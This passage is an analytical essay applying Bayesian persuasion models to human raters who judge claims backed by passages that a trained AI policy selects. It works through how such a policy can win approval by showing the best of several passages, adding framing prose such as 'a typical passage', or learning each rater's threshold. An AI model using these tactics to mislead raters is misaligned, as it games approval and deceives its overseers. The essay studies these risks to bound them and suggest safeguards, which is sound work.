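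The seller has no reason to switch to an easier test, because the buyer rejects the product if she sees a result from a test she didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart call such a response a punishing action. A punishing action is optimal for the receiver under some belief, and the sender never prefers it, whatever the truth, to any action obtained under full commitment. If the receiver has such an action, the sender can reach its full-commitment payoff.

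A policy rewarded only for approval meets the condition, since rejection is always its worst outcome. The condition can fail when the sender's preferences depend on the truth. In Arieli and Stewart's example, the sender gains from acceptance when the state is low but prefers rejection when the state is high. A sender with an extra experiment can use it to learn the state privately and disclose nothing when the state is high. For some payoffs, no equilibrium then reproduces the commitment solution.

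The guarantee of at least one experiment also matters. For senders whose preferences don't depend on the truth, Arieli and Stewart prove that the full-commitment payoff is attainable only if, in every state, the chance of having no experiment is no greater than the chance that the commitment solution gives the sender its worst outcome. In the product example, the commitment solution has the buyer adopt every high-quality product, so any chance that the seller has no experiment lowers the maximum payoff. Suppose one seller in ten can't run a test. The buyer must still reject when she sees no result, because otherwise sellers with bad results would hide them. She then adopts at most 90 percent of the high-quality products, and total adoption can't exceed 0.45/0.75 = 60 percent.

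A policy that quotes existing passages can't make them stricter tests. If the number it reads follows the same distribution as the seller's tests, a supportive passage has a likelihood ratio of only 1.93, and a rater with a prior of 0.3 always rejects.

### When the sender falls short of the ceiling

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its sender first runs a public experiment, then may secretly run more, up to a limit only the sender knows, and disclose the results selectively. Under certain conditions, this sender gets less than its commitment payoff in *every* equilibrium.

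The two papers' results agree when the receiver can only choose yes or no. In an example from Dai and colleagues with the same cutoff as the courtroom case, the sender runs its best experiment in public and stops. Once the receiver is ready to approve, more evidence can't help the sender, so the receiver has no reason to suspect that the sender has hidden something.

Grades change this. Suppose the receiver can reject, approve with reservations or approve fully, which is worth 0, 2 or 3 to the sender, and she moves up a grade at beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3. With a prior of 0.3, the best experiment under commitment leaves her at 1/3 in 90 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.8. But if the sender has an even chance of being able to run one more experiment, that plan fails:

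1. At a belief of 1/3, a sender with a spare experiment can secretly find out whether the claim is true and disclose the result only if it is. It then gets 3 a third of the time and expects to get 2 otherwise.
2. The receiver anticipates this, so silence makes her doubt the claim. True claims would now make up only a fifth of the cases in which she hears nothing more.
3. A belief of 0.2 is below 1/3, so she rejects. Senders with no spare experiment suffer for the suspicion that they are hiding something.

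Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving any of the states that the belief leaves possible. Suppose the two sides' payoffs are monotone, meaning roughly that higher actions suit the sender and higher states call for higher actions. Then the sender can get its commitment payoff whatever the odds on its capacity only if every belief that its best experiment can lead to is credible. Otherwise, the sender gets less than that payoff whenever the receiver is uncertain enough about the capacity, for instance when the number of extra experiments is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some large n.

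The proof compares senders of different capacities. A sender that can run t + 1 extra experiments can copy a sender that can run t, and use the last experiment to prove the truth when doing so raises its payoff. If the receiver often held a belief that was not credible, each additional experiment would raise the sender's payoff by at least a fixed amount. With enough possible capacities, these gains would add up to more than the highest payoff in the game.

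The shortfall disappears if the receiver knows the capacity, because the sender can then make all its remaining experiments uninformative and disclose every result, which proves that it is hiding nothing. The shortfall nearly disappears if the receiver is almost certain of the capacity. In the revised version, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), the shortfall likewise requires both sufficient uncertainty and a possible gain from selective disclosure. According to its abstract, there can otherwise be equilibria in which the sender gets its commitment payoff.

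The conflicting conclusions come mainly from different assumptions about what the receiver believes after an unexpected disclosure, although Arieli and Stewart also leave out the public first experiment. In their main result, the receiver may then believe anything, so she could reject a claim even when shown proof that it is true. That threat deters the sender from secretly looking for proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept what the evidence proves. Arieli and Stewart also consider a requirement of this kind, and find that their result then needs a stronger condition on punishments. When the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' credibility condition.

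The stricter assumption fits raters better, since few would reject a claim because a genuine quotation had settled it unexpectedly. Under that assumption, the ceiling can in principle be reached when raters approve or reject, but it may not be reachable when they give grades. Neither result lowers the receiver's floor. According to Dai and colleagues, Felgenhauer and Loerke found that the receiver gets more precise information when the sender can experiment in secret than in the standard model.

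### Evidence that varies in strength

A passage in the running example either supports the claim or doesn't, but real evidence also varies in strength. Di Tillio and colleagues model each observation as the true value plus random noise, and whether known selection helps or hurts depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Showing the highest of k observations raises the observed value on average. An evaluator who knows k can correct for that, but the selection also changes how widely the noise is spread.

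With normally distributed noise, the higher of two observations has a standard deviation 17 percent smaller than a single random one, because the thin upper tail makes the highest values cluster together. The evaluator therefore learns more as k grows, and in the limit she learns the true value exactly. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, so the highest values spread out instead. In the running example, a supportive passage becomes worthless as k grows, because every claim ends up with one and no passage can be more than supportive.

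The Gumbel distribution, often used to model extreme values, lies on the boundary between cases where selection helps and cases where it hurts. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by the natural logarithm of k. An evaluator who knows k subtracts this shift and is neither better nor worse off. If k is equally likely to be 1 or 5, she doesn't know whether to subtract 0 or 1.61, and the standard deviation of the noise she faces rises from 1.28 to 1.51. The 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues proves that any uncertainty about k makes her strictly worse off in this case.

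The draft also compares payoffs under normal noise when k is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the evaluator could find out which it was, she would get half the gain from knowing that k is 2. Without finding out she gets less than half, but she often still does better than with a random observation, unless she strongly favours acceptance from the start. If she strongly favours rejection, as many cautious raters would, the uncertainty barely reduces her payoff.

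An evaluator who is uncertain about k may also respond less favourably to an extremely favourable observation than to a moderate one, because the extreme one may be a sign that the sender searched through a great many. According to the draft, a strategic sender who has both would be tempted to hold back the more favourable one.

The version published in *Econometrica* in 2021 shortens this discussion to a paragraph. Di Tillio and colleagues still say that their results on helpful selection hold under a small amount of uncertainty and that Gumbel noise produces a strict loss, but they omit the comparison under normal noise. They warn that greater uncertainty tends to harm the evaluator and call a general characterization an open problem. The encouraging result for normal noise is therefore a worked example from a draft, and nobody has shown how far it extends.

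### Why the odds are correct in these models

Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, compare a sender who announces its signalling rule with one who keeps it secret. When the rule is secret, the receiver has to guess it, and in equilibrium her guess must match what the sender does. Li and Zhu find that secrecy never raises the sender's equilibrium payoff. It makes no difference in games of pure conflict, and in some other games the sender loses nearly all the payoff it would get by announcing the rule.

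Secrecy can hurt the policy badly when its messages prove nothing. In the running example, suppose the policy can simply recommend approval and the rater can't see its rule. It would recommend approval for every claim, and she would guess this, ignore the recommendation and reject. The policy would get no approvals, compared with 60 percent if it could commit to the prosecutor's rule and she could see it do so.

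In these models, the receiver's guess about the sender's strategy is correct because equilibrium is defined that way. In Arieli and Stewart's example, the buyer knows that the seller has a 50% chance of being able to run another test because the model assumes both sides know this. She knows which test the seller uses because equilibrium requires it. Neither assumption explains how a person would come to hold these beliefs.

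A rater of a trained policy would need a source for her odds, such as audits of many similar policies. In the running example, she has to know whether the chance of random drawing is above or below 90.4 percent. She cannot learn this from a model that starts with the correct odds.

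## Raters who are wrong about the selection

A rater with the wrong odds can fall below her no-information floor long before the policy's approval rate passes the ceiling. Suppose she is 95 percent sure that a policy draws its passage at random, and thinks that otherwise it shows the best of five. She then approves every claim that comes with a supportive passage. If only 80 percent of such policies actually draw at random, she approves 54 percent of claims on average, below the 60 percent ceiling, and loses 0.03 per claim. Her approval rate passes the ceiling only if fewer than about 65 percent of the policies draw at random. A developer who sees an approval rate above the ceiling can therefore conclude that raters are misjudging the evidence, but can't conclude from a lower rate that they are judging it well.

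### A naive rater who sees selected passages

A naive rater treats every passage as a random draw, so she approves whenever she sees a supportive one. The table shows how well she performs when the policy instead reads several passages and shows her the best one.

| Passages the policy reads | Claims she approves | Approved claims that are true | Her average belief | Her payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
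| 1 | 45% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 65% | 45% | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 76% | 39% | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 88% | 34% | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 98% | 31% | 0.52 | −0.38 |
| No limit | 100% | 30% | 0.53 | −0.40 |

Both bounds fail as soon as the policy reads a second passage. Her beliefs also violate Bayes plausibility. Under best-of-5, they average 0.48 when only 30 percent of claims are true. A developer who knows the share of claims that are true, but not which ones, could use this as a test. If raters' stated beliefs average well above that share, the raters are taking the evidence too favourably. Raters can still pass the test and be wrong. Azrieli and Das point out that people who move only part of the way from their prior to the correct belief also have beliefs that average to the prior.

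A naive rater can do worse than the last row of the table. Suppose the policy draws at random when a claim is true but searches without limit when it is false, perhaps because false claims need more searching before anything supports them. Out of 100 claims, the rater then approves 24 of the 30 true ones and all 70 false ones. She loses 0.46 per claim, more than she would lose by approving everything without reading.

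### How the ceiling rises with the error

The argument behind the approval ceiling still works for a mistaken rater if there is a limit on how mistaken she is. Correctly computed posteriors average to the prior whatever she believes. Suppose that, for every passage she might see, her belief exceeds the correct one by at most d. She approves only when her belief is at least t, so the correct belief is then at least t − d. At least a share t − d of the claims she approves are therefore true, and approved true claims can't make up more than p of the total. Hence

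approval rate ≤ p / (t − d),

or 100 percent if that is lower.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the ceiling is 60 percent for a rater who makes no error, 67 percent for an error of 0.05, 75 percent for 0.10 and 86 percent for 0.15. It disappears at an error of 0.20, because a rater who overestimates by that much could approve a claim when the correct belief is only 0.3, the same as the prior. Small errors do limited damage, but the ceiling rises faster as the error grows. An extra 0.01 of error raises it by 1.2 percentage points near zero and by more than 3 near 0.20.

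The naive rater facing best-of-5 believes 0.533 when the correct figure is 0.340, so d is 0.193. The bound on her approval rate is therefore 98 percent, close to 100 percent, where it would no longer limit approval. She actually approves 88 percent of the time, because a supportive passage raises her belief above the cutoff of 0.5 rather than exactly to it.

The bound can be much tighter. Suppose a rater with a prior of 0.4 knows that the policy selects passages but thinks it reads three when it reads five. After a supportive passage, her belief is 0.502 when it should be 0.445. The informed ceiling for her prior is 80 percent, and her error of 0.057 raises it to 90.3 percent. She actually approves 89.9 percent of claims and loses 0.10 per claim she judges. Although she allows for selection and her error is small, she falls below her floor because her belief is so close to the cutoff.

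The limit on her error also limits her losses. When the correct belief is at least 0.5 − d, she loses at most 2d on average for each claim she approves. For the naive rater under best-of-5, that limit is 0.39, and she loses 0.32 per approved claim.

Only errors that lead to approval matter for these bounds. The naive rater also overestimates after an unsupportive passage, but she rejects either way. A developer who wants to use the bounds should therefore measure raters' errors on the displays they approve, which requires verified outcomes for a sample of those claims.

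### Receivers who choose almost the best action

Chen and Lin prove a similar bound for a much wider range of problems. They limit how much a receiver loses by her choice instead of how wrong her belief is. Her action must have an expected payoff within γ of the best available one, calculated with correct beliefs, except that with probability at most δ she may do something worse. They then show that the sender's payoff can't exceed its usual optimum by more than

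γ / (m × Δ) + δ,

where m is the prior probability of the least likely state of the world, and Δ is the least the receiver can lose by choosing a wrong action when she knows the state. A receiver whose belief is wrong by at most d satisfies the requirement with γ = 2d.

For the rater, m is 0.3 and Δ is 1. If she judges the evidence correctly but presses the wrong button at most one time in 20, γ is 0 and δ is 0.05, so the ceiling rises from 60 to at most 65 percent. A naive rater facing best-of-2 loses 0.107 each time she approves, so we set γ to 0.107 and get a bound of 0.6 + 0.107/0.3, or 96 percent. The bound is correct but loose, since she approves 65 percent.

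The proof repairs the receiver's mistakes by adding true information to the signal. For best-of-2, it works like this:

1. Treat a supportive passage as a recommendation to approve. Fewer than half the recommended claims are true, so an informed rater would not follow it.
2. On a randomly chosen 18.7 percent of claims, replace the recommendation with a correct one. Half of all recommended claims are now true, and an informed rater would approve them.
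3. The ordinary ceiling of 60 percent applies to this repaired scheme. The repair changed the recommendation on at most 18.7 percent of claims, so the original approval rate can't have been above 78.7 percent.

The general formula gives a looser figure because it uses only the size of the receiver's loss, not how often she makes the mistake. Under best-of-5, even the direct calculation is uninformative, because the developer would have to correct 48 percent of the recommendations, and 60 + 48 is more than 100. The theorem also requires γ/(m × Δ) to be below 1, but here γ is 0.32 and the ratio is 1.07, so the theorem doesn't apply.

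It also requires every action to be the single best choice in some state of the world. In a rating interface, "approve" and "reject" meet this condition for a claim that is either true or false. An added "not sure" button does not, because nobody who knew the truth would want to press it. Chen and Lin give an example where the condition fails. The sender gets a payoff of one half from a receiver who chooses her best action and breaks ties in the sender's favour. But one of her actions is never strictly better than the other, so a receiver who chooses only approximately well may never take it, and the sender then gets nothing.

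The upper bound can also fail when the receiver is learning. Chen and Lin show that a sender facing a receiver who uses a standard learning algorithm can always do almost as well as in the classic model, and they give an example in which it does much better. A rater who is gradually learning what a policy's passages mean may therefore be more exploitable than one who makes small errors of a fixed size.

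### Receivers with a known bias

Economists have calculated the exact maximum payoff a sender can expect when the receiver knows the signal structure but updates incorrectly. According to Azrieli and Das, De Clippel and Zhang showed in 2022 that the concave-closure method still works if the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. Her distortion is then included in the sender's payoff function.

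For a rater who approves or rejects, the ceiling is the prior divided by the lowest correct belief at which she approves. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses as an example a rule named after the economist David Grether. In a simple version, the rater raises the likelihood ratio to some power before updating. A rater who squares it overreacts to evidence, so she needs a true ratio of only 1.53 to approve, instead of 2.33. A ratio of 1.53 corresponds to a correct belief of 0.396, which makes her ceiling 76 percent. A rater who takes the square root underreacts and approves only at a correct belief of at least 0.7, which lowers her ceiling to 43 percent.

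This method does not apply to a naive rater, because her belief depends on the words she reads and not on the correct posterior. The same supportive passage takes her to 0.533 however much the policy searched. A policy can therefore make the passage weaker evidence by searching more, without reducing its effect on her. To persuade a rater who overreacts by a known amount, the policy would have to keep the true ratio above 1.53, so even best-of-3, at 1.51, would fail.

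Other mistakes remove the ceiling. Azrieli and Das describe a result by Levy and colleagues on correlation neglect, the error of treating related pieces of evidence as independent. A sender who can send several signals to someone making this error can produce any distribution of beliefs, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a policy draws one passage at random and finds the same text copied on two websites. A rater who starts with a 0.2 probability that the claim is true should move to 0.40 and reject it. If she counts the copies as two independent passages, she moves to 0.64 and approves it. She loses 0.08 per claim this way, even though the policy did not search for favourable evidence.

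### When unnoticed selection does no harm

Selection does not always hurt a naive rater. In the 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues study an "unwary" evaluator who expects a random observation when the sender actually shows the higher of two. They find that she is exactly as well off as with a random observation if the noise is symmetric and she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting before she sees any evidence.

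Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.5, and each passage supports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. With one random passage, a naive rater approves 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If the policy shows her the better of two passages, she approves 96 percent of true claims and 36 percent of false ones. Her average payoff stays at 0.30 because both rates rise by 16 percentage points and true and false claims are equally common. If the policy instead picks the best of five, she approves nearly all true claims but also 67 percent of false ones, and her average payoff drops to 0.16.

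The rater can even gain if evidence varies in strength. Di Tillio and colleagues show this for normally distributed noise and an evaluator who leans towards rejection. Suppose half of all claims are true, evidence for true claims scores one standard deviation higher on average, and the loss from a false approval is four times the gain from a correct one. The rater should then approve a claim only if she thinks the probability that it is true is at least 0.8. The table shows her results if she sets her cutoff for a random observation and never adjusts it.

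| Observations the policy chooses from | True claims approved | False claims approved | Payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3% | 0.035 |
| 2 | 34% | 6% | 0.053 |
| 5 | 65% | 14% | 0.044 |
| 10 | 87% | 26% | −0.082 |

Her high cutoff lies far out in the thin upper tail of scores for false claims, so few of them reach it even when the policy picks the better of two observations. True claims reach it much more often. But this protection is limited, and by ten observations she has fallen below her floor of 0. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that an evaluator can benefit from any given amount of selection if she leans strongly enough towards rejection. Before relying on that result, a developer would need to know roughly how many observations the policy chooses from, which the naive rater gets wrong.

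The direction reverses when evidence has only a few possible values. In the original example, when the policy shows the better of two passages instead of a random one, a naive rater approves another 16 percent of the true claims, but also another 21 percent of the false ones. She gains only if the prior probability that a claim is true is above 0.57. A rater with a prior of 0.7 loses nothing by being naive, because her best decisions are the same however many passages the policy read.

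Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, find the same pattern in a model of medical trials. A treatment may work in Milan, Copenhagen, both or neither. A researcher who wants the treatment approved learns privately whether it works in one of the cities. He runs the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. This choice changes the result only when the treatment works in exactly one city, so every extra approval is for a treatment whose average effect across the two cities is one half. An evaluator who trusts the trial gains from these approvals if adopting the treatment costs less than one half, and loses if it costs more.

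When each effect is equally likely to be present or absent, and half of patients would do well untreated, selection lowers the payoff of a trusting evaluator with an adoption cost of 0.6 from 0.0375 with an honest trial to 0.025, which is still better than having no trial. At an adoption cost of 0.7, her payoff falls from 0.0125 to −0.0125, and she would do better to reject every treatment without reading the results. People who review claims for safety are usually in a position like the demanding evaluator's, because a false approval can do a lot of harm. Whether selection hurts them depends largely on whether the evidence they see can vary in strength.

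### Too much suspicion

A rater can also err by assuming selection where there is none. With a single random passage she loses only 0.03 per claim, but the loss grows with the quality of the evidence. Suppose the policy draws two passages at random and both support the claim. The correct belief is 0.753. If she thinks they are the best two of five, her belief is 0.474 and she rejects the claim. If she does this every time, she loses 0.13 per claim.

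This kind of rater also weakens the incentive to select fairly. She rejects both a policy that draws two passages at random and one that picks the best two of five, so training on her approvals doesn't reward either policy more than the other.

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, analyse a milder form of disbelief, in which people give too little weight to what an algorithm tells them. Their receiver knows the signal structure but moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the correct belief. To bring her to the cutoff t, a sender has to raise the correct belief to

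p + (t − p)/α,

and the ceiling is p divided by this number. The table applies the formula to the rater and adds what she earns when the sender is free to design its evidence and chooses the scheme that wins the most approval.

| Fraction of the way she moves | Correct belief she requires | Approval ceiling | Her payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.05 |
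| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43% | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 31% | 0.29 |
| Below 0.286 | None is enough | 0% | 0 |

Up to a point, the rater's stubbornness helps her, because the sender has to give her better evidence to win her approval. If she moves 0.3 of the way, she earns almost as much as if she always knew the truth. Just below 0.286, she wouldn't approve even if she saw proof, so the sender has no reason to tell her anything. She gains only if the sender can improve its evidence in response, and a policy that quotes existing passages can't. If such a policy shows her one random passage, a rater who moves four-fifths of the way always rejects and earns nothing.

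Her floor holds in either case. Suppose rejecting is better at her prior and approving looks better at her distorted belief. The correct belief lies further from the prior in the same direction, so approving must look even better there. The same reasoning works for any number of actions, because the expected gain from switching between any two changes at a constant rate along the line from the prior to the correct belief.

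A sender does not need to know in advance how stubborn a rater is. In the model by Pan and colleagues, the sender announces a signal structure in each round and sees only how the rater acts. If the sender searches for her cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, its total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their algorithm does better by starting with stronger evidence than necessary and weakening it in small steps, because slightly too much strength loses only a few approvals, while slightly too little loses every approval the evidence was meant to win. The total loss then grows with the logarithm of that logarithm, which rises only from about 2.6 to 3.0 between a million rounds and a billion. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth. The sender can therefore learn quite precisely, from approvals alone, how little evidence a particular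 rater will accept.

The ceilings in the table are for a single message. Azrieli and Das show that a sender who wants approval whether or not the claim is true can do better by sending several messages to such a rater, because she never quite rules anything out. If the first message proves to a Bayesian that the claim is false, the rater who moves four-fifths of the way still gives the claim a probability of 0.06. The sender can then offer a second test that true claims always pass and false ones pass 4 percent of the time. If the claim passes, the rater's belief rises to 0.5 and she approves. This adds about 2 percentage points to the approval rate, all from false claims. A developer can prevent this by having raters judge all the evidence together instead of letting the policy add more after a rejection.

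Stronger suspicion can also leave a rater worse off than if she had not seen the evidence. A rater who starts with a 0.7 probability that each claim is true earns 0.4 per claim by approving everything. If she takes any quotation from an AI as a sign that the claim is false, her belief moves away from the correct one instead of part of the way towards it. She then rejects every claim that comes with a quotation and earns 0.

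## When the policy also tells the rater how to read its evidence

Policies usually write prose around the passages they quote. An answer might introduce a quotation with "most sources agree" or "a typical passage reads". These phrases describe how the policy chose the passage, so they give a selection rule to a rater who may not already have one.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuasion in which everyone sees the same evidence and the persuader supplies only an interpretation of it. The interpretation is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the evidence under each possible truth. For a rater, these are the two chances she needs for Bayes' rule. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the interpretation a model, but "account" is clearer where AI models are also involved.

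### Fit and the limit on belief

The receiver starts with a default account, and the persuader proposes another. She works out each account's fit, which is how probable the evidence was under that account and her prior. If the proposed account fits at least as well as her default, she adopts it and updates by Bayes' rule as if it were true.

A false account can easily fit the evidence better than the true one. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, all five had the same chance of success, which an investor at first considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under this account, the record has a probability of 1.7 percent, and the next startup has a 57 percent chance of success. The entrepreneur proposes that the chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups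 are relevant to the next one. Under that account, the record has a probability of 8.3 percent, so the investor adopts it and raises her forecast to 80 percent.

The rule still limits what a persuader can achieve. Let p be the prior probability that a claim is true:

1. Under the account she adopts, her belief is p times the chance of this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the account's fit.
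2. That chance can't exceed 1, so her belief is at most p divided by the account's fit.
3. She adopts the account only if it fits at least as well as her default. Hence

belief ≤ p / (fit of her default account).

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own proposition gives the same limit for every possible state of the world. They also show that a persuader can produce any beliefs within these limits if the receiver is willing to consider every possible account. In their example, an investor thinks a fund has a 20 percent chance of being good, and his default account gives last year's high returns a probability of 35 percent. A broker can therefore raise his belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent. She reaches this limit by claiming that all good funds and about 19 percent of bad ones have such returns. If she claimed that only good funds have them, her account would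 give the returns a probability of only 20 percent, which is lower than his default does, so he would keep his default.

The broker faces a trade-off between how well an account fits the evidence and how much it changes the receiver's beliefs. An account that makes the evidence unsurprising also gives her little reason to change her mind.

### What the prose can add

The table applies the limit to the rater from the running example, who starts at 0.3 and approves at 0.5.

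| Her default account | Chance it gives to a supportive passage | Her belief after one, without prose | Highest belief with prose | Highest belief with prose after an unsupportive passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random drawing | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Best of 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Even odds on random drawing and best of 5 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
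| Best of 5 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

A rater with no account of her own for how a passage was chosen accepts whatever account the policy proposes. If she assumes random drawing by default, a supportive passage with the right prose can raise her belief to 0.67. If she assumes best-of-5 selection by default, she already expects a supportive passage 88 percent of the time, and prose can raise her belief by only about 0.0001. This second rater never approves a supportive passage, so knowing the selection rule protects her even though she is willing to give it up for a rule that fits better.

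The policy can win her approval with prose only if the passage has a probability of at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 under her default. This equals the approval ceiling because both divide the prior by the cutoff. Prose makes a rater who is unsure of the rule easier to persuade. Without it, she approves only if she is at least 90.4 percent sure of random drawing, but with it, the policy can get her approval when she is only about 65 percent sure.

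A rater can resist such prose without knowing the rule if a developer tells her that the policy shows supportive passages 88 percent of the time and she uses that figure as her default fit.

The protection doesn't extend to the last column. A rater who expects best-of-5 rarely sees an unsupportive passage, and her default makes such a passage so unlikely that almost any other explanation fits better. For example, the policy could write that critics always attack true findings of this kind. A rater who defaults to random drawing is also vulnerable, since 0.55 is above her cutoff. If the policy supplies the right prose each time, she approves every claim and loses 0.40 per claim, compared with the 0.28 that a naive rater loses to best-of-5 without prose.

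This requires a rater willing to consider very strange accounts, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that assuming people will consider every account is unrealistic. They also report that their results keep the same general form if receivers apply a stricter test to a biased persuader. Even a slightly stricter test would help here. If the rater who assumes random drawing by default requires the policy's account to fit 10 percent better than her own, her limit after an unsupportive passage falls just below 0.5.

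#### More evidence and more voices

Showing the rater more evidence can make her easier to persuade. Suppose she sees all five passages in a source, and three support the claim. If she interprets them correctly, her belief in the claim is 0.40 and she rejects it. But a three-to-two split has a probability of only 0.15 under the correct account, so the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. The policy could tell her that this split usually occurs when a claim is true and never occurs when it is false. If she believed this, she would be certain the claim was true.

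Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. More evidence helps the persuader if it is open to interpretation and constrains him if the receiver will read it in only one way. Displaying every passage therefore protects the rater only if she also knows how often passages support true and false claims, and keeps using those rates when the policy argues for a different reading.

After a supportive passage, a critic can offer the rival account that the policy would have found one for any claim. This account has a fit of 1, so no other account can fit better, and it leaves the rater's belief at 0.3. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when at least two persuaders compete for a receiver who will consider any account, there is always an equilibrium in which she keeps her prior. She then gets her no-information floor but learns nothing. The critic's argument works equally well against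 two supportive passages that software drew at random, which should have raised her belief to 0.75.

### Several accounts offered in advance

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) examines what a sender can do without knowing which evidence the receiver will see. The sender offers several accounts beforehand, and the receiver adopts the one that best fits the evidence they see. A developer's help page on how to read quotations could work this way.

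Suppose the rater has no account of her own and reads two on such a page:

- Under the consensus account, sources support every true claim and three in seven false ones.
- Under the suppression account, sources contradict every true claim and three in seven false ones.

A supportive passage has a probability of 0.6 under the consensus account and 0.4 under the suppression account, so she adopts the consensus account and reaches a belief of 0.5. An unsupportive passage has a probability of 0.4 under the consensus account and 0.6 under the suppression account, so she adopts the suppression account and again reaches 0.5. She therefore approves every claim, although either account alone would have led her to reject claims accompanied by one of the two kinds of passage. Her beliefs average 0.5 instead of 0.3, which violates Bayes plausibility.

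Aina proves that such a scheme is possible exactly when the best available fits add up to at least 1. There is one such fit for each thing the receiver might see, and it is the highest fit of any account that leads to the belief the sender wants. The threshold is 1 because an account's probabilities must add up to 1. If the consensus account gives supportive passages a probability of 0.6, it leaves 0.4 for unsupportive ones, so the suppression account must give unsupportive passages at least 0.4 for the receiver to adopt it.

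Aina states the condition in terms of movement, the largest factor by which a belief exceeds its prior. The harmonic mean of the movements can't exceed the number of possible signals. For a rater with cutoff t and a lower prior p, every one of n possible displays can lead to approval if

t / p ≤ n.

In the running example, the ratio is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so two kinds of display are enough. If the rater's prior were 0.2, the ratio would be 2.5 and the sender would need three kinds.

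With more kinds of display, the sender can do more than reach the cutoff. Aina shows that a sender with n kinds of display can produce any beliefs if the prior probability of the least likely state is at least 1/n. If that prior is 0.3, four kinds are enough. A display that never appears can have the same effect. Suppose that, according to the help page, false claims always trigger a warning, but the software never shows one. The rater could then take the absence of a warning as proof that each claim is true, whatever passage she sees.

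The policy can do this in fewer cases if the rater has her own default account of how the passages were chosen. Aina finds that each display then has the same limit that Schwartzstein and Sunderam derived, so the sender loses nothing by speaking first. Every display can lead to approval only if the rater's default gives each one a probability of at most 0.6. A default of random drawing meets this condition, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, but a default of best-of-5 doesn't.

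#### Voters and a disputed election

In Aina's main example, supporters of a politician, Bob, offer two accounts before an election of how the authorities will report the result. Under the official account, the authorities report the true winner 99 percent of the time. Under the conspiracy account, they report Bob as the winner 1 percent of the time if he won and half the time if he lost.

A voter who gives Bob a 70 percent chance of winning becomes more confident that he won, whatever the authorities report. If they report that he won, the official account fits better (0.70 against 0.16), and she ends up over 99 percent sure that he is the legitimate winner. If they report that he lost, the conspiracy account fits better (0.84 against 0.30), and she ends up 82 percent sure that he really won. A voter who starts at 30 percent ends below 1 percent in both cases. The direction of the change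 switches at a prior of one third, so the same two accounts push people on either side of it further apart.

Aina compares this with the 2020 US presidential election. Before the result, Democrats were 10.9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be confident that their own vote would be counted accurately. Afterwards, the gap was 51.7 points. Aina calls this evidence suggestive. Supporters of losing candidates also lost confidence after earlier elections, though by less, and wishful thinking could produce a similar pattern.

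### Whether people choose accounts by fit

These limits depend on how people choose between accounts. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested this with 300 participants who guessed which of two bags a coloured ball came from. Two robots each proposed a way of filling the bags, and a fair draw decided whose proposal the experimenters used. Participants saw both proposals, the ball, and the correct probability under each proposal, so they only had to combine the two probabilities.

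In one task, a participant who judged by fit would raise the probability of bag A from 50 percent to 83 percent after a purple ball, or to 62.5 percent after an orange one. The correct answers were 60 and 43 percent.

The table shows how common each method of combining the accounts was. The last two columns show each method applied to a rater who sees a supportive passage and considers random drawing and best-of-5 equally likely.

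| Method | Share of guesses | Rater's belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the better-fitting account | 33% | 0.340 | reject |
| Average the two beliefs, ignoring fit | 18% | 0.437 | reject |
| Use only the worse-fitting account | 12% | 0.533 | approve |
| Bayes' rule | 8% | 0.405 | reject |

Choosing by fit was the most common method but accounted for only a third of guesses. It remained the most common when Aina and Schneider left out the odds on the two robots, made participants click to reveal the predictions, or added a third robot whose prediction was the correct answer. In half of the cases where they had a participant's guesses for both ball colours, the two guesses moved in the same direction, as the theory of tailored accounts predicts.

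The average guess was only about 5 percentage points from the Bayesian answer, but few individual guesses were close to it. A developer who checked only raters' average belief could therefore miss large errors in both directions.

Aina proves that people who average the accounts, or weigh them by Bayes' rule, stay within the same limits on belief as people who choose the account that fits best. People who use the worse-fitting account can exceed those limits. A rater who knows that the policy uses best-of-5 should dismiss the phrase "a typical passage", because a supportive passage is much less likely under random drawing than under best-of-5. If she accepts the phrase anyway, her belief reaches 0.533 and she approves. If even one rater in eight did this, training on approval would reward the policy for writing the phrase.

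In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested accounts from people who wanted to persuade. Investors saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years and had to estimate its current chance of success. They knew that the chief executive had changed once. An advisor sent each investor an account giving a date for the change and a chance of success under each executive. Some advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was optimistic, some if it was pessimistic, and some if it was accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of advisor they had.

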